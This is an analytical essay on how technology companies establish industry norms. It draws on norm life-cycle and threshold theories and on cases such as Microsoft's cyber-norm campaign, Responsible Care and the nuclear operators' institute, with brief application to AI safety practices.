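# How technology companies try to establish new norms, and when they succeed

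## What a norm is and how norms spread

Technology companies influence conduct in their industry partly by lobbying for and against laws. They also try to shape what people regard as acceptable before any law applies, or where none does. A company may publish a code of conduct and urge its rivals to adopt it, call a product "open" in a sense that suits it, or treat a new use of personal data as ordinary until its customers do the same. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have gone further than most by writing many of the safety rules for their own products. Some of these efforts produce standards that competitors, customers and officials come to expect, while others are ignored. Researchers disagree about why some succeed. Some credit example and persuasion, some the consequences of breaking the rule, and some the advantage a company gains by acting before legislators do.

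In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, the political scientists Finnemore and Sikkink (1998) define a norm as a "standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity". Norms are shared, because only a community can decide what is appropriate. They also have a quality Finnemore and Sikkink call "oughtness". People disapprove when someone breaks a norm. When someone follows it, they give praise or, if the norm is well established, don't notice.

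A common practice, unlike a norm, carries no sense that people ought to follow it. If most software companies released their updates on Tuesdays, one that switched to Thursdays would owe nobody an explanation. A promise creates an obligation, but only for whoever made it. If one company promises to delete customer records after a year, its rivals do nothing wrong by keeping theirs longer. A law binds everyone it covers, and courts enforce it whether or not anyone thinks it is right. A promise can become a norm if people come to feel that any decent company would make it. If everybody ignores a law and nobody minds others ignoring it, no norm supports that law.

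Calling something a norm does not mean approving of it. Finnemore and Sikkink point out that slavery survived because slaveholders and many others believed it was appropriate, and every norm looks good to the people promoting it. A company could therefore succeed in establishing a norm that leaves the public worse off.

### The three-stage model

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein coined the term "norm entrepreneur" in 1996 for people who set out to change a social norm. Finnemore and Sikkink, who were writing about governments, put such people at the start of a "life cycle" with three stages: emergence, cascade and internalisation. Different actors and motives drive each stage.

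In the emergence stage, norm entrepreneurs try to persuade a first group of states. Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker, saw the battle of Solferino in 1859 and later helped found what became the Red Cross, which pressed armies to treat medics and the wounded as neutral. Dunant needed an organisation to work through, as norm entrepreneurs generally do. He also needed a persuasive way to describe the problem, and the choice of words can matter a great deal. Campaigners against "female circumcision" made little progress, partly because many people valued male circumcision. They gained far more support once they called the practice "mutilation" and presented it as violence against women.

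Finnemore and Sikkink find it hard to explain most norm entrepreneurs without empathy, altruism or sincere belief in an idea. Companies fit this description poorly because they usually stand to gain from the norms they promote. Microsoft, for example, has campaigned for norms against cyberattacks by governments, which would also protect its own products. A commercial motive may make outsiders suspicious, but it doesn't rule out success, because the model does not strictly require selflessness. Finnemore and Sikkink also describe norm entrepreneurs as highly calculating people who plan in detail how to change what others want, and they accept that following a norm can be self-interested.

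The cascade stage begins when enough states have accepted the norm that the rest start to follow quickly. Early adopters praise states that accept the norm and criticise those that don't, sometimes adding material rewards and sanctions, while international organisations and campaign networks monitor who complies. Governments adopt the norm because they want to be seen as legitimate, to belong, and to be well thought of. Women's suffrage shows this change in motive, since every country that gave women the vote before 1930 did so under strong pressure from suffrage organisations at home, while countries after 1930 did so without such pressure.

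Internalisation is the last stage of the process, when people stop debating the norm and comply out of habit. Few people now debate whether women should vote, for example. Much internalisation happens through professions, because training teaches doctors, soldiers or economists what to value as well as what to know.

A tipping point separates a norm's emergence from its cascade, and Finnemore and Sikkink claim that it rarely comes before about a third of states have adopted the norm. Women's suffrage took from 1848 to 1930 to reach twenty states, roughly a third of those then existing, and some forty-eight more countries followed in the next twenty years. Support for a ban on anti-personnel landmines reached sixty states, again about a third, in May 1997, and by that December 124 had joined the treaty. Finnemore and Sikkink also claim that some adopters matter more than others. A state is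 "critical" if the norm cannot achieve its purpose without it, which is why the support of France and Britain, both producers of landmines, mattered more than that of a country that had no mines. Not every critical state has to agree, however, and the landmine norm spread even though the United States refused the treaty.

The claim that some adopters matter more than others applies to companies more easily than the one-third figure does. A pledge to test dangerous AI models means little if the only companies that sign it build harmless ones. The one-third figure is less certain because researchers identified those tipping points in hindsight. Finnemore and Sikkink call their own propositions tentative and say that nobody had yet explained why norms reach a tipping point or how to predict when one will.

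### Thresholds and committed minorities

The sociologist Granovetter (1978) offers one possible explanation in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*. He supposes that each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. For example, 100 people might be in a square where a riot could start. One has a threshold of 0 and will break a window unprompted, another has a threshold of 1, another 2, and so on up to 99. The person at 0 acts, and the person at 1 sees one rioter and joins in. Two rioters are enough for the person at 2, and this continues until all 100 are rioting.

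If a second person with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the instigator still breaks a window, but everybody else is waiting for at least two rioters, so the number of rioters falls from 100 to 1. The change raises the average threshold from 49.5 to 49.51.

Granovetter writes the process as r(t + 1) = F[r(t)], where r(t) is the share of the crowd rioting at time t and F(x) is the share whose threshold is x or lower. The spread stops when F(r) = r, meaning that the people already rioting are the only ones whose thresholds have been met. In the first crowd, one rioter meets the thresholds of two people (those at 0 and 1), two rioters meet the thresholds of three, and the riot keeps growing until it reaches 100 people. In the second crowd, one rioter meets the threshold of only one person, the instigator, so the spread stops there.

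The two crowds are almost identical, but a newspaper would describe the first as a mob of radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a lone troublemaker. Granovetter therefore warns that it is risky to infer people's beliefs from what a group ends up doing, or to assume that a shared norm guided it. The same caution applies to an industry. If twenty companies adopt the same way of handling data, all twenty may think it proper, or most of them may have been waiting to see whether their competitors would get away with it.

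The example probably exaggerates how fragile real cascades are. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) note that Granovetter's article did not test the model on real behaviour and assumes people follow their thresholds exactly. When they simulated people who occasionally act too early or hold back too long, most of the unpredictability disappeared, because sooner or later someone acted before enough others had, which kept the cascade going. They also describe a group in which everyone would follow a single leader but nobody is willing to lead. That group never acts if thresholds are rigid, but a little randomness can start it by accident.

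A laboratory experiment addresses more directly how large a determined minority must be to change a convention. For *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) recruited 194 people online and placed them in ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, software randomly paired the members of a group and showed both partners a picture of a face, and each partner typed a name for it. Partners earned money if they typed the same name and lost money otherwise. Players saw only their own and their partner's choices, yet every group soon settled on a single name.

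The researchers then introduced confederates who pushed a different name and never gave way. When the confederates made up 21% of the group or less, they failed, and on average only 6% of the other players were using the new name by the end. In every group where they made up 25% or more, most of the others switched. Minorities of 25 to 27% won over between 72% and 100% of the other players. In one pair of groups, the minority that succeeded had only one more confederate than the one that failed. Earlier estimates of the share needed to change a norm, from simulations and from studies of women in organisations, had ranged from 10% to 40%.

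Centola and colleagues say that 25% is not a universal figure. In their model it varies with, among other things, how many past encounters people take into account. The experiment is also weak evidence about companies for other reasons. Its players were anonymous and equal in power, whereas a few large firms dominate many technology markets. Both names were equally easy to use, so once the rest of the group switched, every player profited by switching too. Companies often have the opposite incentive, because a company that ignores a costly safety rule gains an advantage over rivals that accept it. Such a company is a free rider, since it benefits from the reputation the rule gives the industry without bearing the expense. The confederates held firm because the experimenters had told them to, and a company's commitment has no such guarantee. The players also didn't think a mismatched name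 was *wrong*. They had a convention, like driving on the right, with very little sense that people ought to follow it.

The researchers did extend their model to people biased towards the existing convention, and found that a slightly larger minority could still change it. This addresses the concern that people may be stubborn, but not the concern about free riders.

### What happens after a norm has spread

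Finnemore and Sikkink built their model by generalising from existing research, and they illustrate it mainly with women's suffrage and the laws of war, both of which succeeded. The entrepreneurs, organisations and skilful framing found in successful campaigns may be just as common in campaigns that failed, so successes alone cannot show that these features made the difference. The one failure the article discusses is temperance, which many suffrage campaigners also supported but which never reached a tipping point. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that norms about legal equality or bodily harm to the innocent spread more easily than others. They may be right, but a single failure is weak evidence, and the suggestion offers little guidance on a question such as how much of an AI model's training data its developer should publish.

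Another objection is that the model is too linear. *Things We Lost in the Fire* (Deitelhoff and Zimmermann, 2013) reports that this complaint is growing. The model includes much conflict in the emergence stage but little after the tipping point, as if a norm could only become more established from then on. Finnemore and Sikkink did say that many norms never reach the tipping point, but they said much less about norms that pass it and later decay, as some researchers believe the prohibitions on torture and on mercenaries have. *Between Banyans and battle scenes* (Wolff and Zimmermann, 2015) reports that by the mid-2010s, scholars of liberal norms had moved away from linear accounts and towards the study of contestation, or open dispute over norms.

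Antje Wiener, a political scientist at Hamburg, did much to develop that idea. *A Theory of Contestation* (Wiener, 2017), a summary of her book, uses "contestation" to mean both objecting to a norm and engaging with it critically. Her later interview, *The Concept of Norm Contestation* (Wiener, 2020), separates reactive contestation, in which people object to a norm or break it, from proactive contestation, in which they work out what it means and how to put it into practice. She argues that only a contested norm can be a good one, because widespread obedience does not show that the people affected had any say. Her guiding principle is the old legal maxim that what affects all must be approved by all. By that standard, a rule that companies agree among themselves has a problem from the outset, however faithfully they keep it. Niemann and Schillinger identify a difficulty with Wiener's position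 in *Contestation 'all the way down'*. If the meaning of a norm is always open to dispute, it becomes hard to say what people share when they share a norm.

Deitelhoff and Zimmermann argue that whether dispute strengthens or destroys a norm depends on what people are disputing. In a dispute over application, both sides accept the norm but disagree about whether it covers a given case or what it requires there. In a dispute over validity, one side denies that anyone should have to follow the norm. If AI companies had a norm of testing new models for dangerous abilities, an argument about whether a minor update counts as a new model would concern application, while an argument that such tests are worthless would concern validity.

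Two international norms illustrate the difference between arguing over how to apply a norm and arguing over whether it is justified. In 2005 the members of the United Nations accepted a "responsibility to protect", under which other states should step in when a government fails to protect its people from genocide and similar crimes. Governments have argued about it ever since. When a cyclone struck Myanmar and the ruling junta refused foreign help, France's foreign minister invoked the norm, but other governments rejected his interpretation. The dispute clarified that the norm does not normally cover natural disasters. Governments agreed to ban commercial whaling in 1982, and by the end of the decade it had stopped, partly because of American threats of sanctions. Later the argument moved from how to apply the ban to whether it was justified at all, and the norm weakened.

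A decade later, *International Norm Disputes* (Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues, 2023) reached much the same result with a larger comparison, of four contemporary norms and two historical ones. It found that disputes over whether a norm is valid tend to weaken it, while disputes over how to apply it leave it robust unless they become permanent. In the contemporary cases, people turned against a norm itself when they came to see the institutions behind it as unfair. The relative power of the challengers mattered more in the historical cases.

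Six cases about states cannot establish how companies behave, and the two sorts of dispute are harder to tell apart in practice than in theory. Stimmer's *The Politics of International Norms* shows that parties can agree on the norm that justifies an action and still disagree about what action it calls for. A company may therefore praise a norm while interpreting it so that it requires almost nothing. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's scheme would classify this as a dispute over application, and so as harmless in most cases. That seems too generous when the company that wrote the rule also decides what it means.

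### Four tests of acceptance

Nobody can observe a norm directly, but people give evidence of one whenever they feel they must justify their behaviour. Finnemore and Sikkink give the example of the United States explaining why it had to keep using landmines in South Korea. It would have had no need to explain this without an emerging norm against landmines. They also insist on measuring a norm separately from the behaviour it is supposed to influence. Otherwise the reasoning is circular, because companies' compliance is the only evidence for the norm that is supposed to explain it.

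Behaviour still matters, though. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann consider a norm stable as long as people still call a breach a breach and compliance stays fairly high, since people will eventually stop treating a rule as binding if everyone breaks it. Four questions cover both conditions, and they apply to any norm that a company sponsors.

1. Do outsiders treat the norm as an obligation? Outsiders here are people who had no part in writing it, such as customers, officials, journalists and independent researchers. Praise for one company's generosity is not enough. They have to expect the same conduct of any company in its position.
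2. Do rivals follow it? Adoption by competitors shows that a rule has spread beyond its sponsor, and adoption by those best placed to defeat its purpose shows the most.
3. Do breaches draw excuses or penalties? An excuse counts in the norm's favour, because a company that pleads special circumstances concedes that the rule normally applies. Lost customers, resignations and public censure count as penalties. If a company drops the practice and neither explains itself nor hears any complaint, there was probably no norm.
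4. Does it hold when it is costly? Keeping a rule that costs nothing is weak evidence of commitment. The telling moments come when compliance would mean a delayed product, a lost sale or ground given up to a competitor, as with an AI developer's promise to hold back a model until its safeguards are ready.

Whether companies follow a practice and whether they feel obliged to follow it are separate questions. Rivals may all follow a practice because it is profitable, without feeling any obligation. Companies may also break a rule often and apologise each time, which is a sign that the norm is real but has little effect on what they do. A single verdict of "accepted" or "not accepted" would hide this difference, and the two cases need different remedies. Companies in the first case have yet to be persuaded that they ought to follow the practice, while those in the second already agree that they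 should follow the rule and need a stronger reason to do it.

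## The view that companies can lead by example and persuasion

The most optimistic view of company-sponsored norms is that a firm can adopt a better practice, explain why others in its industry should follow, and persuade enough of them that the practice becomes normal. Henry Dunant did roughly this for the treatment of wounded soldiers. This requires persuasion to work even when everyone knows that the company stands to gain.

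Annegret Flohr and three colleagues argued for this view in their 2010 book, *The Role of Business in Global Governance*. Hurel and Lobato, in *Unpacking Cyber Norms*, summarise the contrast that Flohr's team draws between companies and campaign groups. Campaigners mostly argue, lobby and shame. A company starts by changing its own behaviour, which other companies can copy, and they may eventually make a joint promise. It can also lobby its peers, help set up a body to look after the rule, and later help revise the rule. Flohr's team accepts that motives vary. Some companies want to head off regulation and others feel responsible for a problem.

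Companies seem to promote norms most when their reputation is at stake. Gorwa and Peez, in a chapter of Broeders and van den Berg's *Governing Cyberspace* (2020), report Flohr's finding that firms selling to consumers were far more likely to promote norms than firms selling to other businesses. They also draw on Nicole Deitelhoff and Klaus Dieter Wolf's study of how companies accused of complicity in human rights abuses sometimes end up writing the rules. Such a company first denies responsibility, then makes small concessions, then accepts the norm and builds it into its procedures. It is then paying to meet a standard that its competitors ignore, so it tries to get them to adopt it too.

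This partly answers the free-rider problem, because the company that bears the burden of a rule has a reason to persuade others to adopt it, though it may not have the means to do so.

### The means of persuasion

The fullest account of those means is *Constructing Norms for Global Cybersecurity* (2016), by Martha Finnemore, who co-authored the three-stage model, and the legal scholar Duncan Hollis. They include firms among the possible norm entrepreneurs. Their main complaint about existing efforts is that people argue over a norm's content and neglect how it would come to be accepted.

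An entrepreneur has to frame the problem, which means describing it so that a particular group seems responsible for fixing it. In February 2016 a US court ordered Apple to bypass the security of an iPhone used by one of the San Bernardino attackers. The government described this as access to a single device. Apple described it as a back door that would weaken encryption for everyone, refused to comply, and appealed to the public. Both sides wanted people to accept their description, but the dispute was never resolved in court because the government dropped the case after the FBI paid an outside party to open the phone. Once people have adopted a frame, it is hard to replace, and Finnemore and Hollis think this gives an advantage to whoever moves first. A latecomer has to show that its proposal improves on the first mover's as well as on the status quo.

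An entrepreneur can also attach a new rule to one that people already accept. This takes less effort than starting from nothing, and the new rule may gain some of the old one's legitimacy. This approach also has drawbacks. Governments used the Wassenaar Arrangement, an existing export control agreement that grew out of Cold War security politics, to restrict trade in hacking and surveillance software. The resulting rules favoured security over research and met growing resistance, especially in the United States.

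The entrepreneur then seeks allies. If a few successful or prestigious actors adopt a rule early and the entrepreneur presents it as best practice, others may copy them because they want the same success or want to belong to the same group. In September 2015 the United States and China agreed not to steal commercial secrets by hacking. Britain and Germany soon sought similar agreements with China, and the G20, a group of large economies, endorsed the norm that November.

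That case is weaker evidence for the power of example than it seems. The United States had brought criminal charges against five Chinese military officers the year before, and experts were still debating in 2016 whether China meant what it had promised. Finnemore and Hollis treat incentives as one of three tools for spreading norms, alongside persuasion and socialisation (the process by which newcomers learn to behave as a group expects). A company that relies on example alone leaves some of these tools unused.

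Finnemore and Hollis have two replies to the worry that companies sign up for the wrong reasons. First, people can share a norm without agreeing on its purpose. Many people in computing expect anyone who finds a security flaw to disclose it responsibly. Software companies want this to protect their profits, governments to protect national security, and users to protect their privacy. Some researchers want it because they earn bounties, and others because they think it is right. Second, an insincere promise can become a real one. The Soviet Union accepted human rights commitments in the Helsinki Accords of 1975 without meaning them, and activists then had a text to hold it to. Both replies seem right to me, but a company can't use them to predict which insincere promises will become real. Finnemore and Hollis also say that failure may be the most common outcome.

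### Microsoft's campaign

Researchers have studied Microsoft's attempt to limit cyberattacks by governments more closely than any other case of this kind. Microsoft had a reputation to repair after documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 showed that it had in 2007 become the first partner in PRISM, a programme through which the National Security Agency obtained users' data. In December 2013 Microsoft, Apple, Google and others published an open letter asking for limits on government surveillance. Gorwa and Peez suggest, as one possible reading, that what followed was the last steps of Deitelhoff and Wolf's sequence, in which a company that has broken a norm becomes a promoter of it. Hurel and Lobato, in a later chapter of the same book, add that Microsoft had a commercial reason, because it was moving its business towards cloud services and governments would not store their data with a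 company they distrusted.

Microsoft published five principles for cybersecurity norms in 2013 and proposed norms for governments in December 2014. Maurer (2018), in *Private Companies Take the Lead on Cyber Security*, recalls that Microsoft was often the only company he saw at international meetings on the subject. Some officials objected that it was proposing rules for states but none for its own industry. Microsoft's 2016 paper also covered industry, and critics then asked why only Microsoft was making the argument.

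The officials had a point, because a company gives up very little by asking governments to stop attacking its products. The view that companies lead by example depends on their changing their own conduct first, but Microsoft's campaign began by asking governments to change theirs. Hurel and Lobato also notice this but consider it new, since Microsoft was acting partly like a campaign group that tries to change states and partly like Flohr's corporate entrepreneurs.

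On 14 February 2017 Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, used a speech at the RSA Conference, a large security industry event, to call for a Digital Geneva Convention. Governments would promise six things:

- not to target technology companies, the private sector or critical infrastructure;
- to help companies detect, contain and recover from attacks;
- to report software flaws to the manufacturer and not stockpile, sell or exploit them;
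- to show restraint in developing cyberweapons;
- to prevent the spread of such weapons;
- to limit offensive operations so as to avoid mass damage.

Smith also wanted an independent organisation to investigate attacks and name the governments behind them. He wanted technology companies to act as a neutral "Digital Switzerland" and not help any government carry out attacks.

The proposal was a clear example of grafting. The original Geneva Conventions protect civilians in war, and Smith compared the technology industry's role to that of the Red Cross. The analogy made the proposal easy to grasp, and it drew wide attention. Gorwa and Peez make the obvious criticism that a profit-seeking company was borrowing the good name of a humanitarian organisation with three Nobel Peace Prizes.

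Governments were unenthusiastic. According to Hurel and Lobato, they replied that plenty of initiatives already existed and that they struggled to see what a new convention would add. Other sceptics said that some of the vulnerabilities came from insecure software. Some states thought a company had no business proposing rules for them, and others feared undermining the United Nations, where a group of government experts had agreed on eleven voluntary norms in 2015. The group met again in 2017 but failed to produce a report. This might have given Microsoft an opening, but no treaty followed, and by November 2018 Smith was calling the convention a "long-term aspiration".

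### The Accord, the Charter and the Paris Call

In April 2018, Microsoft and 33 other companies signed the Cybersecurity Tech Accord. Maurer reads it as partly an answer to both complaints. It had many sponsors, and it bound companies. Signatories promised to protect all their customers everywhere, not to help governments attack "innocent citizens and enterprises", to help users and developers defend themselves, and to work together on threats. The first signatories included Facebook, Cisco, Dell, Oracle and Nokia. Two months later, Digital Watch's *Industry cyber norms* listed Apple, Amazon and Google as absent.

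Membership grew to 110 by July 2019, though Google still had not joined. Gorwa and Peez counted 63 American companies, 39 European ones, and none from China, Russia or Israel. More than a third sold information security, so their business was already to protect customers from attack.

Other companies also tried to lead. In February 2018 the German manufacturer Siemens and eight partners had launched the Charter of Trust, whose ten principles dealt mainly with how companies design and supply products. Its signatories wanted security built in by default, responsibility along the whole supply chain, and compulsory independent certification for critical infrastructure. Because they asked for binding rules, the Charter is an exception to the idea that companies write codes only to avoid legislation. It had 16 members by July 2019.

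Governments joined in when France took up the cause. On 12 November 2018 President Emmanuel Macron launched the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace, which Microsoft had helped to prepare. (The Paris Call for AI Safety of 2026 is a different document.) Supporters endorsed nine voluntary principles. *Cyberspace and Geopolitics* (Ruhl, Hollis and colleagues, 2020) traces several of them to the UN experts' reports and one, on protecting the internet's core infrastructure, to an independent commission.

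The nine principles include some of what Microsoft had asked for, such as measures against the spread of malicious software and the theft of intellectual property, as well as its themes of secure products and help for victims. But none of the nine headings covers the two proposals that would have hindered intelligence agencies most, a duty to report software flaws instead of stockpiling them and an independent body to name attackers. It is also hard to say how much Microsoft contributed even to the principles that match its proposals, because the G20 had already condemned commercial hacking in 2015.

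By January 2020 the Paris Call had more than 1,000 supporters, including 76 countries and 631 companies. Every member of the European Union had signed, as had Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, but the United States, China, Russia and India had not. Ruhl and colleagues describe a workshop where some participants thought the United States would have been more likely to join if it had been given a say in the drafting. Others doubted whether a signature meant much when the Chinese company Huawei could sign just by stating its support.

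### What critics found in the Accord

Gorwa and Peez argue that the Accord was neither shared nor understood, a serious criticism if norms are shared understandings. The text had four points and eight sentences. Some members described it as an effort against cybercrime, and one compared it to NATO's promise of collective defence. Smaller firms used their announcements to present themselves as industry leaders alongside Microsoft and Facebook.

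The Accord also included no way to check whether its members kept it. Gorwa and Peez compare it with the Global Network Initiative, an earlier agreement on privacy and censorship whose member companies undergo an independent assessment every two years. The Accord's members promised only to report publicly on their progress.

The Tech Accord's most demanding promise covered only attacks on citizens and enterprises, so a signatory could help one government attack another without breaking it. A signatory could also keep handing over customers' data under a court order, which often gives a government what it would otherwise get by hacking. Global Partners Digital's *Microsoft's Tech Accord*, a response from a civil-society organisation, welcomed the promise to protect users everywhere but asked who would decide which of them were "innocent", a word reportedly added at the last minute. It also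 suggested that the companies might be trying to show they could behave well without new legal duties, just as European data protection law was about to impose some.

Gorwa and Peez give a good reason not to dismiss the Accord as publicity. Only 40 of the 110 members issued a statement about joining, and Facebook, Cisco and Dell were among those that did not. Companies that joined only for good press would presumably have announced it.

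### How the case does on the four tests

By January 2020, 343 civil-society organisations had signed the Paris Call, so its principles had some support well beyond Microsoft. There is less evidence that anyone thought technology companies had a moral duty to join the Accord. Gorwa and Peez could not establish why Google stayed out, which suggests that nobody had made Google explain its decision.

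A hundred companies followed Microsoft, but that number overstates the campaign's success with rivals. Apple, Amazon and Google, whose example would have counted most, did not join. The Paris Call had the same problem with states. A rule against government hacking needs the support of the governments that do the most of it, and as of January 2020 none of the three biggest cyber powers had signed on.

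The campaign looks weakest when companies or governments break norms. Maurer argues that a clear norm is valuable even when people violate it, because it gives everyone a standard to judge them by, as the ban on chemical weapons does. I find this persuasive for clear norms, but it is difficult to accuse a company of breaking a promise as loose as the Accord's. Several governments blamed Russia for the 2017 NotPetya attack, which did roughly $10 billion of damage worldwide, but Broeders and van den Berg note that no state was willing to say the attack had violated international law.

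Companies did sometimes accept the cost of standing up to their own government. Apple fought the order to unlock the iPhone, and Microsoft challenged an American warrant for emails stored in Ireland. But both disputes began before the Accord existed, and Apple did not sign it. The companies more likely acted because customers expected protection and losing their trust would have harmed the companies more than a court case. The disputes are evidence of a norm about protecting users' data, but they do not show that the Accord created it.

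A defender of this approach could answer that it is too early to judge. Women's suffrage took more than eighty years to reach its tipping point, and the Paris Call had existed for only fourteen months when Ruhl's team counted its supporters. Hurel and Lobato would add that the Digital Geneva Convention was only one part of Microsoft's strategy, which also aimed to make the company a legitimate participant in discussions that states had kept to themselves. That effort has had some success. France worked with Microsoft on the Paris Call, and in December 2019 a UN working group on cybersecurity invited companies, academics and civil society to a consultation, the first time states there had actively sought such advice. Microsoft's campaign probably contributed to that invitation, though it was not the only cause.

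Still, a company can be included in discussions about a norm without getting the norm accepted. People who defend the view by asking for patience also need to say how long to wait, since otherwise no failure could count against the view.

### What this view predicts for AI

If example and persuasion work on AI developers, a safeguard should spread in stages. First, a respected developer adopts it before anyone requires it, publishes it in enough detail for others to copy, and presents it as what any responsible developer would do. One or two rivals of similar standing follow, which is roughly the "race to the top" that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has hoped for. Smaller and newer companies then copy the leaders to be taken seriously. Finally, customers and officials come to expect the safeguard from every developer.

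Law is the last step in this process. Similarly, in international law, a practice that states follow consistently for long enough becomes binding once they accept it as law. Domestic legislators can move faster, and their job is easier if most of an industry already does what they want to require. Companies that have paid for a safeguard may even support a law requiring it, because their competitors would have to pay too. The members of the Charter of Trust, for example, supported binding rules for security.

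Microsoft's experience suggests paying most attention to the second step, in which others copy the rule. A hundred imitators followed Microsoft, but Google did not. For AI, the imitators that matter are other frontier developers, the companies building the most capable models, and they would have to copy the expensive parts of the rule. If they adopt a policy with the same title but omit anything that might delay a product, legislators will have little settled practice to write into law.

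## The view that industry rules hold only when breaking them is costly

Google suffered no visible harm from staying out of Microsoft's Cybersecurity Tech Accord, and the companies that signed would have risked little by breaking it, because nobody checked whether they complied. Many economists who study self-regulation would therefore have expected little from the Accord. They think a shared rule lasts only if each company does better by keeping it, or if rivals, customers or the state can make a company lose more than it gains by breaking it.

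### Two games

These two conditions belong to different situations, which a pair of small games with invented numbers can separate.

In the first, two companies sell software that has to exchange files, and each must choose format A or format B. If they choose the same format, each earns $10 million. If they choose different ones, customers are annoyed and each earns $2 million. Once one company has settled on A, the other would lose $8 million by using B, so it will follow the rule "use A" without anyone enforcing it. This is true even if the second company would have preferred B and earns only $6 million with A, because it would still earn less by using B alone. Game theorists call this a coordination game. The players in Centola's experiment, who had to agree on a name for a face, were also in one.

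In the second game, two chemical manufacturers share a bad reputation. Each can spend $6 million to cut its pollution. The public can't tell the two apart, so a clean-up by either one improves the reputation of both and is worth $4 million to each. The table gives one company's profit in millions of dollars.

| | Rival cleans up | Rival does not |
|---|---|---|
| Company cleans up | 2 | −2 |
| Company does not | 4 | 0 |

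Whatever the rival does, the company is $2 million better off if it doesn't clean up its pollution. The rival is in the same position, so neither cleans up and both end up with nothing, although each would have had $2 million if both had cleaned up. Each would like to free-ride on the other's clean-up.

The temptation to cheat grows with the number of companies. Suppose each clean-up is worth $1 million to each of eight manufacturers. If all eight clean up, each still makes $2 million. But a company that stops saves $6 million and loses only $1 million, so it gains $5 million by cheating, up from $2 million in the earlier example.

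If inspectors catch a cheat with probability p and the penalty is F, a company that cares only about money will keep the rule when p × F is larger than its gain from cheating, which is $2 million in the two-company game. If inspectors catch one cheat in ten, the penalty has to exceed $20 million. If they catch half, it has to exceed $4 million. If nobody inspects, no penalty is large enough. If a trade association's worst punishment is expulsion, and expulsion costs a member perhaps $3 million, the association would have to catch more than two cheats in three.

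If the game goes on for years, rivals can penalise cheating themselves by ending their own clean-ups as soon as they see it. In the two-company game, a company that cheats then makes $4 million in the first year and nothing afterwards, instead of the $2 million a year it would make by keeping the rule. Keeping the rule is more profitable if the company values a dollar next year at more than 50 cents today. But the rivals have to notice the cheating, and they punish it by polluting more, which harms people who live nearby.

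### The threat of regulation

Even if cheating pays, companies write rules for themselves, largely because they fear something worse. Nash compared the environmental codes of American trade associations and found that codes emerged only in industries that the public and government saw as lacking self-control, untrustworthy or inherently unsafe.

In 1998 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, sent Congress a report on web privacy. Online advertising firms responded by founding the Network Advertising Initiative, which let people opt out of tracking by its members. *Privacy Preference Signals* (Hils, Woods and Böhme, 2021) records that the group started with 12 members and had 4 by 2004. Membership recovered after the FTC held a public meeting on the subject, and reached 75 by 2010. The collapse of many internet companies after 2000 may account for some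 of the departures, but the timing fits the idea that companies join when they expect a law and leave when they don't.

Such a threat gives companies a reason to do just enough to end it. Critics of the advertisers' scheme complained that its narrow definition of tracking left out many techniques.

### Responsible Care

The best-known test of self-regulation without penalties comes from the chemical industry. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and polls showed most people blamed the industry as a whole. In October 1989 the main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted the Responsible Care programme and made it a condition of membership.

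Members accepted ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes governed companies' practices but not their results. For example, a member had to keep reducing waste and releases but could set its own target, and could have complied by using less office paper. Each company assessed itself once a year and its chief executive signed the result, but no outsider had to check it. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member but had never done so.

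In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), the management researchers King and Lenox asked whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. They used the reports on toxic chemical releases that American factories must file with the Environmental Protection Agency. Their sample covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Of these companies, 130 were members in 1990 and 160 by 1996.

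For each plant they added up the releases of 246 chemicals, weighted by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated what a plant of that size in that line of business would normally release in that year, and used the difference as the plant's score. Averaging a company's plants gave a score for the company. Finally they compared yearly changes in these scores, allowing for the company's size, its starting level of pollution, how far it specialised in chemicals, and how well known it was. (They measured this last item by asking business students whether they recognised the name.)

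Members improved more slowly than non-members and had polluted more to begin with. Large and well-known companies were more likely to belong, as one would expect of those with the most to lose from a bad reputation, but so were companies that polluted more than others in their line of business. King and Lenox think such companies could use membership as a smokescreen, to look like everyone else and to argue after an accident that they had followed accepted practice.

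The gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company only with itself at other times, which removes any lasting differences between companies. That comparison relies on companies that joined or left during the period, and there were few. King and Lenox therefore hesitate to conclude that the programme slowed its members down, though they are more confident that it didn't speed them up.

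Responsible Care may also have worked in a way that King and Lenox's comparison would miss. Toxic releases across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, and the decline sped up after 1990, mostly among companies outside the programme. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn critics' attention to non-members, which would mean it did some good, though not in the way its sponsors advertised.

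They explain the members' poor showing by what the industry was trying to protect. Fishermen who agree to limit their catch need there to be fish, whereas chemical companies needed the public to think better of them, and a trade association can try to improve public opinion without doing much about pollution. The industry later tightened the programme. By 2002, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), it had replaced the codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme that third parties verified.

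### The nuclear operators' institute

American nuclear operators had accepted much closer supervision a decade earlier. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and that December the industry created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other*, calls the result a transformation of nuclear safety and credits self-regulation with much of it. The operators were hostages in the sense that an accident at one company's plant could turn the public against all of them.

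The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which looked for models the oil industry might copy, described how INPO worked around 2010. INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. A team of about 20, many of them on loan from other operators, spent two weeks preparing, two weeks at the site and another week or two on its report. Every year INPO's president gathered the chief executives of the 26 operating companies in a private room and read out a grade for each site, from 1 (the best) to 5. An executive whose plant received a 4 had to explain it to the others at the meeting. A 5 meant a shutdown, and no site had received that grade since the late 1980s.

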